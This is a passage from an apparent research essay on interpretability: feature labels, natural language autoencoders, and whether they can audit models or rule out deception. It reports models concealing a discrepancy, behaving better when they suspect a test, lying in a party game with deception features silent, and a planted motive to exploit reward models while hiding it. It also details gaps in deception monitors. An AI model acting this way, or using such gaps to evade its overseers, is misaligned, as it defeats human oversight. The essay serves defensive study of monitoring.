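The experiments so far fit two explanations. Activation labels may guide edits within a feature's normal range and fail only when researchers push the feature beyond it, or they may contain little information about effects at any strength. To test this, researchers could take several hundred features whose labels had passed a strict activation test, so that false labels couldn't explain a failure. Readers would see a prompt, a feature's label and a few possible next words, and predict whether an edit would make each word more likely, less likely or neither. Other readers would get the same prompts with another feature's label or no label, because people can guess from the prompt alone that "school" is likely to follow "primary". A further group would get a description that includes the feature's effects, written using different prompts from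 those in the test.

The edits would range from natural to extreme. For the natural edits, researchers would find two passages whose internal states are nearly the same except for the feature, such as one with "don't stop" and a close variant without the negation. They would set the feature's activation in one passage to its value in the other, then check that the edited state was no further from natural states than natural states are from each other. They would then ablate the same features, and steer them at one, two and five times their highest natural activation. They would also predict each edit's effect from the network's gradients, to see how much of it anyone could have foreseen from the network itself.

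If true labels beat shuffled ones on the natural edits but lost that advantage as the steering grew stronger, the defenders would be right that steering had tested something the labels were never meant to describe. If the labels gave no advantage even on natural edits that clearly changed the output, the range would not explain the failure. The answer might also depend on the layer, with labels helping early in the network and failing near the end, as the results for SAEExplainer suggest.

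The natural condition couldn't include features like A and B, because no passage activates one without the other. An engineer who wants to change just one of them has to try the edit or calculate its effect from the weights.

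## Auditing: can a partly false explanation still find what is wrong?

Auditors can use explanations that are often false, as long as enough of them help find real problems. A wrong explanation only wastes an auditor's time, provided that other evidence exposes the mistake, whereas an engineer who edits a model because of a wrong explanation may damage the model.

Auditors also have a growing need for leads. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic has had to investigate models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

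In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that puts internal states into words. Its explainer is trained to write text from which another model can predict the internal state, so prediction is both its training goal and the test of its output.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A feature label describes one feature over many texts, whereas an NLA describes a model's whole internal state at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model under study:

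- The verbalizer receives an internal state in place of a word, and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the internal state. It uses the model's layers up to the one the state came from, followed by a simple learned transformation.

Let h be the internal state, scaled to length 1, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's prediction. Training minimises the average squared error,

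L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average state. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that give smaller reconstruction errors, and a penalty keeps its writing close to its initial style.

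That initial style came from Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. When the researchers began with plain copies of the model under study, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an internal state in place of a word. They therefore had Opus 4.5 summarize many text snippets, prompting it to imagine what a language model reading each snippet would be "thinking about" in order to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the internal states, and the reconstructor to predict the states from the summaries. This initial training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

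NLAs matter for feature explanations because both are judged by whether a reader can recover the network's internal numbers from the text. If meeting that standard made explanations true, training directly on it should produce true explanations.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested features more directly by giving a verbalizer the direction of a single SAE feature instead of an internal state. This sometimes produced a reasonable label. When they gave feature labels to the reconstructor, its predictions almost never resembled the features' directions. They call these trials "super unscientific" and suspect that the comparison needs a correction they haven't worked out.

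### What the training rewards

The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the descriptions are false by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Another model extracted the checkable claims from each description and compared them with the text. About 64% of claims about themes were true, but only 28% of claims about named people and things and 24% of claims about other details were. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

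The researchers had some reason to expect it to fall. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than losing an unrelated one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a claim helps if it moves the reconstructor's prediction toward the right state, and that true claims help more only because they are usually the closest to that state.

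Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models. They found that as the FVE rose, so did an index combining the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing faults, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A judge compared each claim with the source text, and a reader model that saw only the description answered questions about the text and tried to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

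| Model described | Claims the text doesn't support | Questions answered correctly | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The first column may overstate the problem. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text didn't state or imply it, so a correct claim about what the model was about to write could count against the NLA.

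One of their examples shows how such false descriptions can still be useful. The text gave a person's stage name and then his real name. The description gave several made-up names as his real name, including "Kristopher Ellis", but a reader could still learn from it that the text was about somebody's real name.

Descriptions also became more specific and informative during training, even though they became less accurate. Lek and colleagues took the probability the reader gave to the right answer after reading the correct description, and divided it by the probability the reader gave to that answer after reading the description of a very similar text with a different answer. The typical ratio rose from between 1.8 and 3 after the warm start to between 3.3 and 11 after a few hundred steps of training on reconstruction.

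The loss can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an internal state is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. Left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess stays the same and the description doesn't lower the loss. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state along with the description, and trained it to remove the noise. Knowing that the state is horizontal then helps, because it rules out up and down. NLAs trained this way kept much of the gain in usefulness, and their unsupported claims increased less.

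### Training from false descriptions

In August 2026, a replication on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries in its warm start. The researchers changed what Claude wrote, kept the rest of the training the same, and used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had.

First they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, because Qwen is very unlikely to hold such a view. After the warm start, the verbalizer's descriptions reliably included the sentence, but training on reconstruction removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the text of the summaries, which should have been harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did.

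These results support the method. Descriptions have a length limit, so words repeated for every state take up space the verbalizer could use to distinguish one state from another. An NLA is therefore unlikely to keep attributing a fixed opinion to a model just because the summaries did.

False claims that vary with the text are another matter. The researchers next told Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but entirely false, and compared the resulting NLA with one trained normally:

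| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

An NLA 99.3% of whose claims were implausible thus reconstructed internal states almost as well as the normal one. Someone who saw only the two FVEs could not have told which NLA had learned from falsehoods.

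"Plausible" here means true of the text. For example, the claim that a passage about greyhounds concerns dogs is plausible, whatever the model was computing when it read the passage. The experiment doesn't show how many of the claims were true of the model's computation, because nobody has a description of that computation in words to compare them with.

The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions can work so well. One is that a few true details may be enough. Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. The last paragraph of an NLA's description concerns this final token and matters most for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

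The other reason is that the false claims may follow a pattern. If the verbalizer always describes exercise advice as a book on rehabilitation, the reconstructor can learn that "a book on rehabilitation" means exercise advice. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. If the verbalizer swaps "refuses to stop" and "agrees to stop" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before predicting, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions would mistake refusal for agreement and agreement for refusal.

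Other experiments give some support to both reasons. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed each of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA to a false alternative. Only about 2% of these changes clearly affected reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses content that is present. But reconstruction also still worked after paraphrasing and got much worse when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject and very little on particular facts. In small artificial models where the true content was known exactly, Dingeto also found private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on, in all five runs of standard training.

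Anthropic's researchers looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but these tests would not detect a code that depends on meaning. For example, if "cat" stood for dogs, its French translation, "chat", would too.

In the replication, the descriptions were mostly no more truthful than the summaries they had started from. This is a particular problem for auditors, because the verbalizer learned to write about a model's "thinking" by imitating Claude's guesses.

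### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's researchers used their descriptions to examine Opus 4.6 before its release, although they knew the descriptions were unreliable. They read the descriptions for general themes and for claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They then looked for other evidence.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

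This suggested that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this. This was a strong check because the NLA had no influence on the data. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91", active from the original problem onwards, contributed more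 than a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

At the token where the model gave its answer, the descriptions also mentioned deception. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, since the tokens before it showed no sign of a plan to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of where the number came from, but it doesn't test that interpretation.

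The researchers could also test a description by editing it. They asked for the second line of a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the first line, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit", as if the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers then took these steps:

1. In the description, change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
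2. Run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and let Δ be the difference between the two predicted states.
3. Add this difference to the model's own state at the line break, at a chosen strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. Some of the other lines were odd or broken. Replacing the state outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest this may be because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer.

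Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering might simply have made words about mice more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction.

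Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which adding the direction works like telling the model that even numbers are penalised. On either reading, the state influences the answer, but the experiment doesn't settle whether "belief" is the right word for it. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

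### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but researchers also wanted to detect suspicions it didn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs of such suspicions in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, though the model never mentioned them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

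To get these figures, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model judged any one of them to be. This makes the results sensitive to rare mistakes. If errors were independent, a false alarm on only 0.6% of descriptions would flag

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

of transcripts. The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that false alarms aren't that common everywhere, but they might be more common on text that looks like a benchmark.

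The researchers couldn't compare the results with the model's actual beliefs, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was usually higher on tests than in real use. In six tests, it rose when they steered the model toward a direction associated with being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in every one.

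These checks make it likely that the descriptions track a real difference in the internal state. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks. Their objection matters more when an auditor wants to conclude that the model behaved well *because* it represented the prompt as a likely test than when the auditor only wants to know which tests the model represents as artificial.

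An earlier assessment addressed that second question without NLAs. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the safety evaluations of a model released in 2025. The model did very well on alignment tests, but its responses often included remarks that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly accounted for the model's low deception rates.

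Anthropic's researchers compared internal features over the course of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger, and were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. On one set of tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to roughly 8%.

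Here the auditors could learn something important even if the labels were slightly wrong. When they suppressed the features, the behaviour changed, so the good results had depended at least partly on whatever those features represent. Explaining why the behaviour changed requires more accurate labels. A model may behave worse because it has become less suspicious of fake emails and is easier to fool, even if it never represented the situation as a test. Strong steering can also disrupt a model in general, so the effect should be compared with that of equally strong steering along unrelated directions.

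The problem persists in a later model, Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

### Finding a planted motive

Nobody knew beforehand what there was to find in these audits. Sam Marks, who had questioned what the DeepMind experiments on sparse autoencoders showed, created a case with a known answer in 2025. He and his colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive for auditors to look for.

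The motive was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. It then learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. An auditor who notices only that the model adds chocolate to recipes has found a symptom, and to win must discover that the model has learned about the errors and is exploiting them.

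Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied its tools. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's internal states, and found one that linked the behaviour to known errors in reward models.

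SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with an SAE only if it had been trained on the same documents as the model. NLAs also raised the success rate for agents that could search all the training data. But they didn't help agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because those agents found the fictional study almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

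A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit, but auditors can repeat their work. If runs were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be 72% to 80%, compared with at most 26% at the lower rate. An auditor who couldn't check the reports might have one correct report and nine wrong ones, with no way to tell which was correct. With a reliable check, the auditor would find a correct report after examining seven or eight on average, instead of more than thirty.

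In the game, a grading model with access to the planted answer did that check. The researchers changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from internal states, because the earlier version had undervalued reports that relied on it. The change was reasonable, but it probably helped NLAs more than other tools.

They also knew from earlier work which layer of this model represents errors in reward models, and they trained the NLA there. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would lack this advantage. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the network, the depth used for the other Claude NLAs, mentioned particular preferences but never the underlying motive.

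The source of the information in the successful descriptions is also uncertain. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had learned about the fictional study too. It may have read the motive from the internal state, or the recipe may have triggered what it had learned about the study. An auditor looking for the motive could use the description in either case, but it would show what the model represented while writing the recipe only if the verbalizer read the motive from the internal state.

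Nobody has yet directly tested whether auditors need true descriptions. Researchers could repeat the game with an NLA trained from false summaries, since it should reconstruct the states about as well as a normal one. If agents won as often with it, they would be relying on general themes that false claims still convey. Much worse results would mean that the truth of the descriptions matters to auditors in a way the FVE doesn't measure.

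### Claims that nothing else can check

Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that identifies the internal state and a part that explains what the state does. Suppose an NLA describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to predict the state. The auditor often wants the second part, but replacing it with a false account changes the score only if the new wording changes the predicted state.

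They argue that auditors lack independent checks in the cases where they most need them. When a model conceals a goal, researchers know the truth only if they planted the goal themselves. This seems right about direct confirmation, but the language-switching case shows that auditors can sometimes test a claim indirectly. In that case, a claim about how the model represented the user led to a prediction about the training data, which the data could have contradicted. A vague claim, such as that the model "feels uneasy", gives auditors much less to test.

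Šekrst and Geld propose extending the rabbit-to-mouse method to explanatory claims. Auditors would edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and auditors should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the claim implies. This steering test could produce some false alarms and miss some true claims, since even the rabbit edit succeeded only about half the time.

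Dingeto suggests preparing for the check during training, by adding predictors that encourage the model to store chosen information in a form that a linear probe can read. Auditors can then compare a description with the probe's output. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, a probe gave a random true claim a higher score than a random false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to be false while keeping their reconstruction scores high, the figures were 95% with the extra training and 51% without it. But the method covers only information chosen beforehand, so it can't confirm a description of a problem nobody expected.

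Denamganaï tested what readers can learn from NLA descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model read a description and tried to pick the true account of a conversation from among similar but false ones. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled descriptions and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When it read the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. Readers did much better when they only had to identify which conversation a description came from. An auditor can therefore use these descriptions to find the right part of a transcript, but should get the details from the transcript itself.

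The transcript does not help with questions about the model's own processing. In another experiment, Denamganaï ran the model on multiple-choice questions with and without hints to find out when a hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the model's internal state, so the state contained the information. But the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, so an auditor reading them would have had no lead to check.

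## Trust: what must be shown before an explanation can rule something out

An auditor who gets no leads from an NLA's descriptions, as in the experiment with hints, can still look elsewhere. But in that experiment, anyone who took the lack of leads as evidence that no hint had influenced the model would have been wrong.

One correct lead is enough to find a problem. For example, descriptions of a Russian-speaking user led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data. To rule out a problem behavior, we need the much stronger claim that the feature would be active whenever the model behaved that way. This must hold for every input that matters, including rare ones and kinds that nobody has collected yet.

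### A deception feature and a million transcripts

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its balanced accuracy is ½(0.90 + 0.99) = 0.945, and 0.90/0.91, or 99%, of its alarms are right. Someone then runs it on a million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive:

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
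|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Now fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. The feature works exactly as before, but honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

This feature could still be very useful to an auditor, who would find 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts by reading about 10,000 instead of a million. That is about one deceptive transcript for every 112 read.

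For trust, the second column matters more. Of the silent transcripts, 99.999% are honest, but so are 99.99% of all the transcripts. The feature's silence lowers the chance of deception about tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 99,000. The rest of the reassurance comes from the assumption that deception is rare. Someone who began with even odds that a transcript was deceptive should still put the chance at 9% after seeing the feature stay silent.

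Even the tenfold figure assumes that future deception will resemble the deception in the test set. If the misses are independent, the feature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing five deceptive transcripts in a row. But all ten missed transcripts might involve faked test results in code, and the feature might never fire on those. It would then miss the next five of that kind too, and no one could tell this from the 90% average.

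An average score over ordinary text is even weaker evidence. A random sample of 1,000 of these transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including any deceptive ones. The positive cases in the usual tests are also passages selected because the feature fires on them, so they can't include a deceptive transcript on which it doesn't fire.

### Feature sensitivity

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how often a feature activates on new text that resembles text known to activate it. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 short activating excerpts and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

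They tested 2,061 features from a million-feature dictionary trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's detection test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Across all features, the correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24.

The low scores seem to reflect gaps in the features rather than bad imitations in the new texts. Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's activating excerpts without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

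Unlike explanation scoring, this method has the language model write new texts without seeing an explanation of the feature. When a feature doesn't activate on a text that fits its explanation, the explanation may be too broad, or the feature may activate on only some instances of the concept. An explanation score can't distinguish between the two. In early trials, adding automatically generated explanations to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

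Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features, but fell to 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often the features fire. Larger dictionaries are attractive for safety work because they contain more specific features, but those features seem less reliable as detectors.

High sensitivity is still only weak evidence that something is absent. If a "deception" feature fires only on characters lying in novels, the language model will write more scenes from novels for the test, and the feature could score 1.0 without ever firing when a model deceives its user. The test also uses only ten texts, and a feature that fires on all ten could still miss about a quarter of such texts, at the usual 95% confidence level.

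The study also left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the excerpts. Together these filters removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. A feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour would probably be removed.

### Feature absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a general concept but doesn't fire on some instances because a more specific feature fires on them instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on words beginning with S. It detected these words with an F1 score of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short".

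The model could still spell "short", and a linear probe could still read the first letter from its internal state. The information had moved to another feature, which fires on variants of the word "short". That feature's direction points only slightly toward "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature usually does, so it contributed about as much in that direction as the general feature usually would. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

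Training favours this arrangement because it uses fewer active features. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1, with p standing for "starts with S" and c for "short". The internal state at "short" is p + c. A dictionary with separate features for p and c rebuilds it with two activations of 1, so the sparsity penalty ‖h‖₁ is 2. A dictionary whose second feature points along (p + c)/√2 rebuilds it equally well with a single activation of √2, so the general "starts with S" feature can stay inactive and the penalty is only about 1.41.

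This works because "short" always begins with S, so the specific feature can safely include the general direction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data in which one feature was present in 25% of inputs and another in 5%. The SAE recovered both features when they were independent. When the second appeared only alongside the first, the SAE's version of the first did not activate on inputs containing both, which were a fifth of the inputs containing the first.

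"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones. Its absorption rate is the share of words, among those whose first letter a probe identifies correctly, for which none of the letter's main features fire and one other feature clearly represents the letter instead. This rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where the main features fire weakly or several other features represent the letter together.

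Watching the specific features as well would require finding them all, and every extra feature adds false alarms. If ten features each fired on 1% of honest transcripts, independently of one another, at least one would fire on 9.6% of them. In the earlier example, that would mean about 96,000 false alarms instead of 9,999.

### Do newer autoencoders fix it?

Some newer designs reduce absorption considerably. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries in nested groups. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to rebuild the internal state on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. A general feature in the first group still has to fire on "short", even if a later group has a specific feature for it, because the first group's reconstruction would otherwise suffer.

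With about 40 features active per token, one SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 and an otherwise similar SAE had a rate of 0.49. Their explanation scores were comparable, so someone using those scores to choose between them could not have told that the second SAE was missing about half of the first-letter cases.

Matryoshka SAEs don't solve the whole problem. Tian and colleagues found that these SAEs also become less sensitive as the dictionary grows. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter design in which a specific feature can fire only if its assigned general feature fires too. On GPT-2 small, both this design and Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than a standard SAE, while a third hierarchical design, Matching Pursuit, had more.

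The strict rule helps only if the SAE pairs the right features, and Cao and colleagues report that some pairs in their trees are still mismatched. Features can fire together without being related in meaning. In one of Cao and colleagues' SAEs, a feature for times and days fired weakly whenever a feature for political words such as "Republican" did.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from 16,384 known features. The best design, again Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.974. The SAEs had room for only a quarter of the features, which made the task harder, but real dictionaries are probably too small as well. Although the conditions suited both methods, even the probes missed about 3% of the cases where a feature was active (recall 0.968).

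A dictionary can also fail in the opposite direction, by keeping a general feature and losing the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this is the cheaper option. Suppose k related concepts are active at once, each consisting of a shared direction plus a part of its own of size α, and let λ be the cost of one active feature. Representing each concept separately costs λk. Using only the shared direction costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

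λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With two concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The formula compares only these two pure strategies, but real dictionaries often mix them. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but distinguish it from a general feature failing to activate. As a result, a dictionary may have no separate feature for the behaviour that a safety claim is meant to rule out.

### Silent while the model lies

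*The Secret Agenda*, by DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), describes a case close to the opening example. The researchers gave 38 language models the transcript of a party game in which the model was secretly the leader of one team and could win by lying about it. All of them lied at least once. In the model whose features they examined this way, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

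Researchers adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying even with those features at their lowest setting. If a model can lie with a feature suppressed, finding the feature inactive can't rule out a lie.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call these results preliminary. They ran few trials for some models and don't establish why the features didn't activate. Absorption may be the cause, or the labels may describe a topic rather than the model's own behavior. A feature that activates on *stories about* betrayal needn't activate when the model itself is misleading someone.

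The labels still have some meaning. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports steering a group of deception and roleplay features in the same Llama model. On a truthfulness benchmark, the model averaged 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. The features therefore affect how truthful some answers are, which is compatible with their being inactive during other lies.

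### Two replies

Defenders of the predictive view can correctly reply, as they could about OpenAI's labels, that a better choice of passages would expose these failures. Including "short" in a simulation test would lower the score of the label "words starting with S", and "words starting with S, except *short*" would score higher. The sensitivity study is a test of this kind. People could also use an accurate label that lists its exceptions to see when not to rely on the feature.

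A test can show that a "starts with S" feature misses the word "short" only if someone includes that word. This is easy for first letters, because anyone can list words that start with S. To test a deception feature, researchers would need examples of deception that they had identified without using the feature, including kinds they hadn't thought of when they built the test. Even a perfect label describes only one feature, so it can't rule out deception produced elsewhere in the network.

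The other reply is that mechanistic evidence can also fail outside the tested range. Ablation showed which feature carried the first letter of "short" in particular prompts, but a different feature might carry it in others. Chanin and colleagues couldn't use their ablation test beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. Several mechanisms can also pass the same causal tests, as they did in the XOR networks.

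This reply shows that causal tests on a sample of inputs have the same basic limit as simulation tests. Mechanistic evidence still has an advantage, because it can show researchers where to look next. Once they knew that sparsity causes absorption, they could predict that other general features would have gaps wherever the dictionary had a more specific feature. The strongest mechanistic evidence would be a proof covering every possible input, but so far the compact proofs described earlier work only for small networks.

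### The evidence a claim of absence would need

The first requirement is enough known cases of the behaviour. If a detector catches all n cases in a test, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. *Rift* (2026) reports a signal, computed from a model's internal states, that was higher for every lie the model had invented than for a truthful answer about the same fact. There were 24 such lies for one model and 11 for another, so the miss rates could still be as high as 12% and 24%. A monitor in real use also wouldn't have the matching truthful answer to compare with.

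Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These cases are hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement might be a mistake, for instance, or part of a role the model was asked to play.

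Even 3,000 cases bound the miss rate only for similar cases, so a broader claim has to meet further requirements:

| What the claim needs | What current methods supply |
|---|---|
| Success on kinds of behaviour not used to find or label the feature | Tests on withheld kinds, such as unfamiliar jailbreaks, which cover only the kinds that someone thought of |
| No other feature that takes over some of the cases | Absorption tests, mostly for first letters |
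| Nothing relevant in the part of the internal state that the SAE fails to rebuild | Probes on the original state, where labelled examples exist |
| Evidence that the model can't produce the behaviour while the feature is off | Ablation and steering on limited sets of prompts |

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test in the second row from first letters to families of concepts. The test in the last row can quickly reject a bad claim. Researchers suppress the feature and try hard to get the behaviour anyway. If the behaviour appears, the feature's inactivity can't rule it out. If it doesn't, the claim has passed one test, on the prompts they tried.

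Present methods could support a narrower claim. Researchers might train a model to fake test results on a known set of coding tasks, check several hundred instances, and report that the feature missed fewer than 1% of them. That would be a reason to use the feature as one of several monitors on similar tasks, but it wouldn't justify removing the other monitors or trusting the feature on a model that had learned to fake results in some other way.
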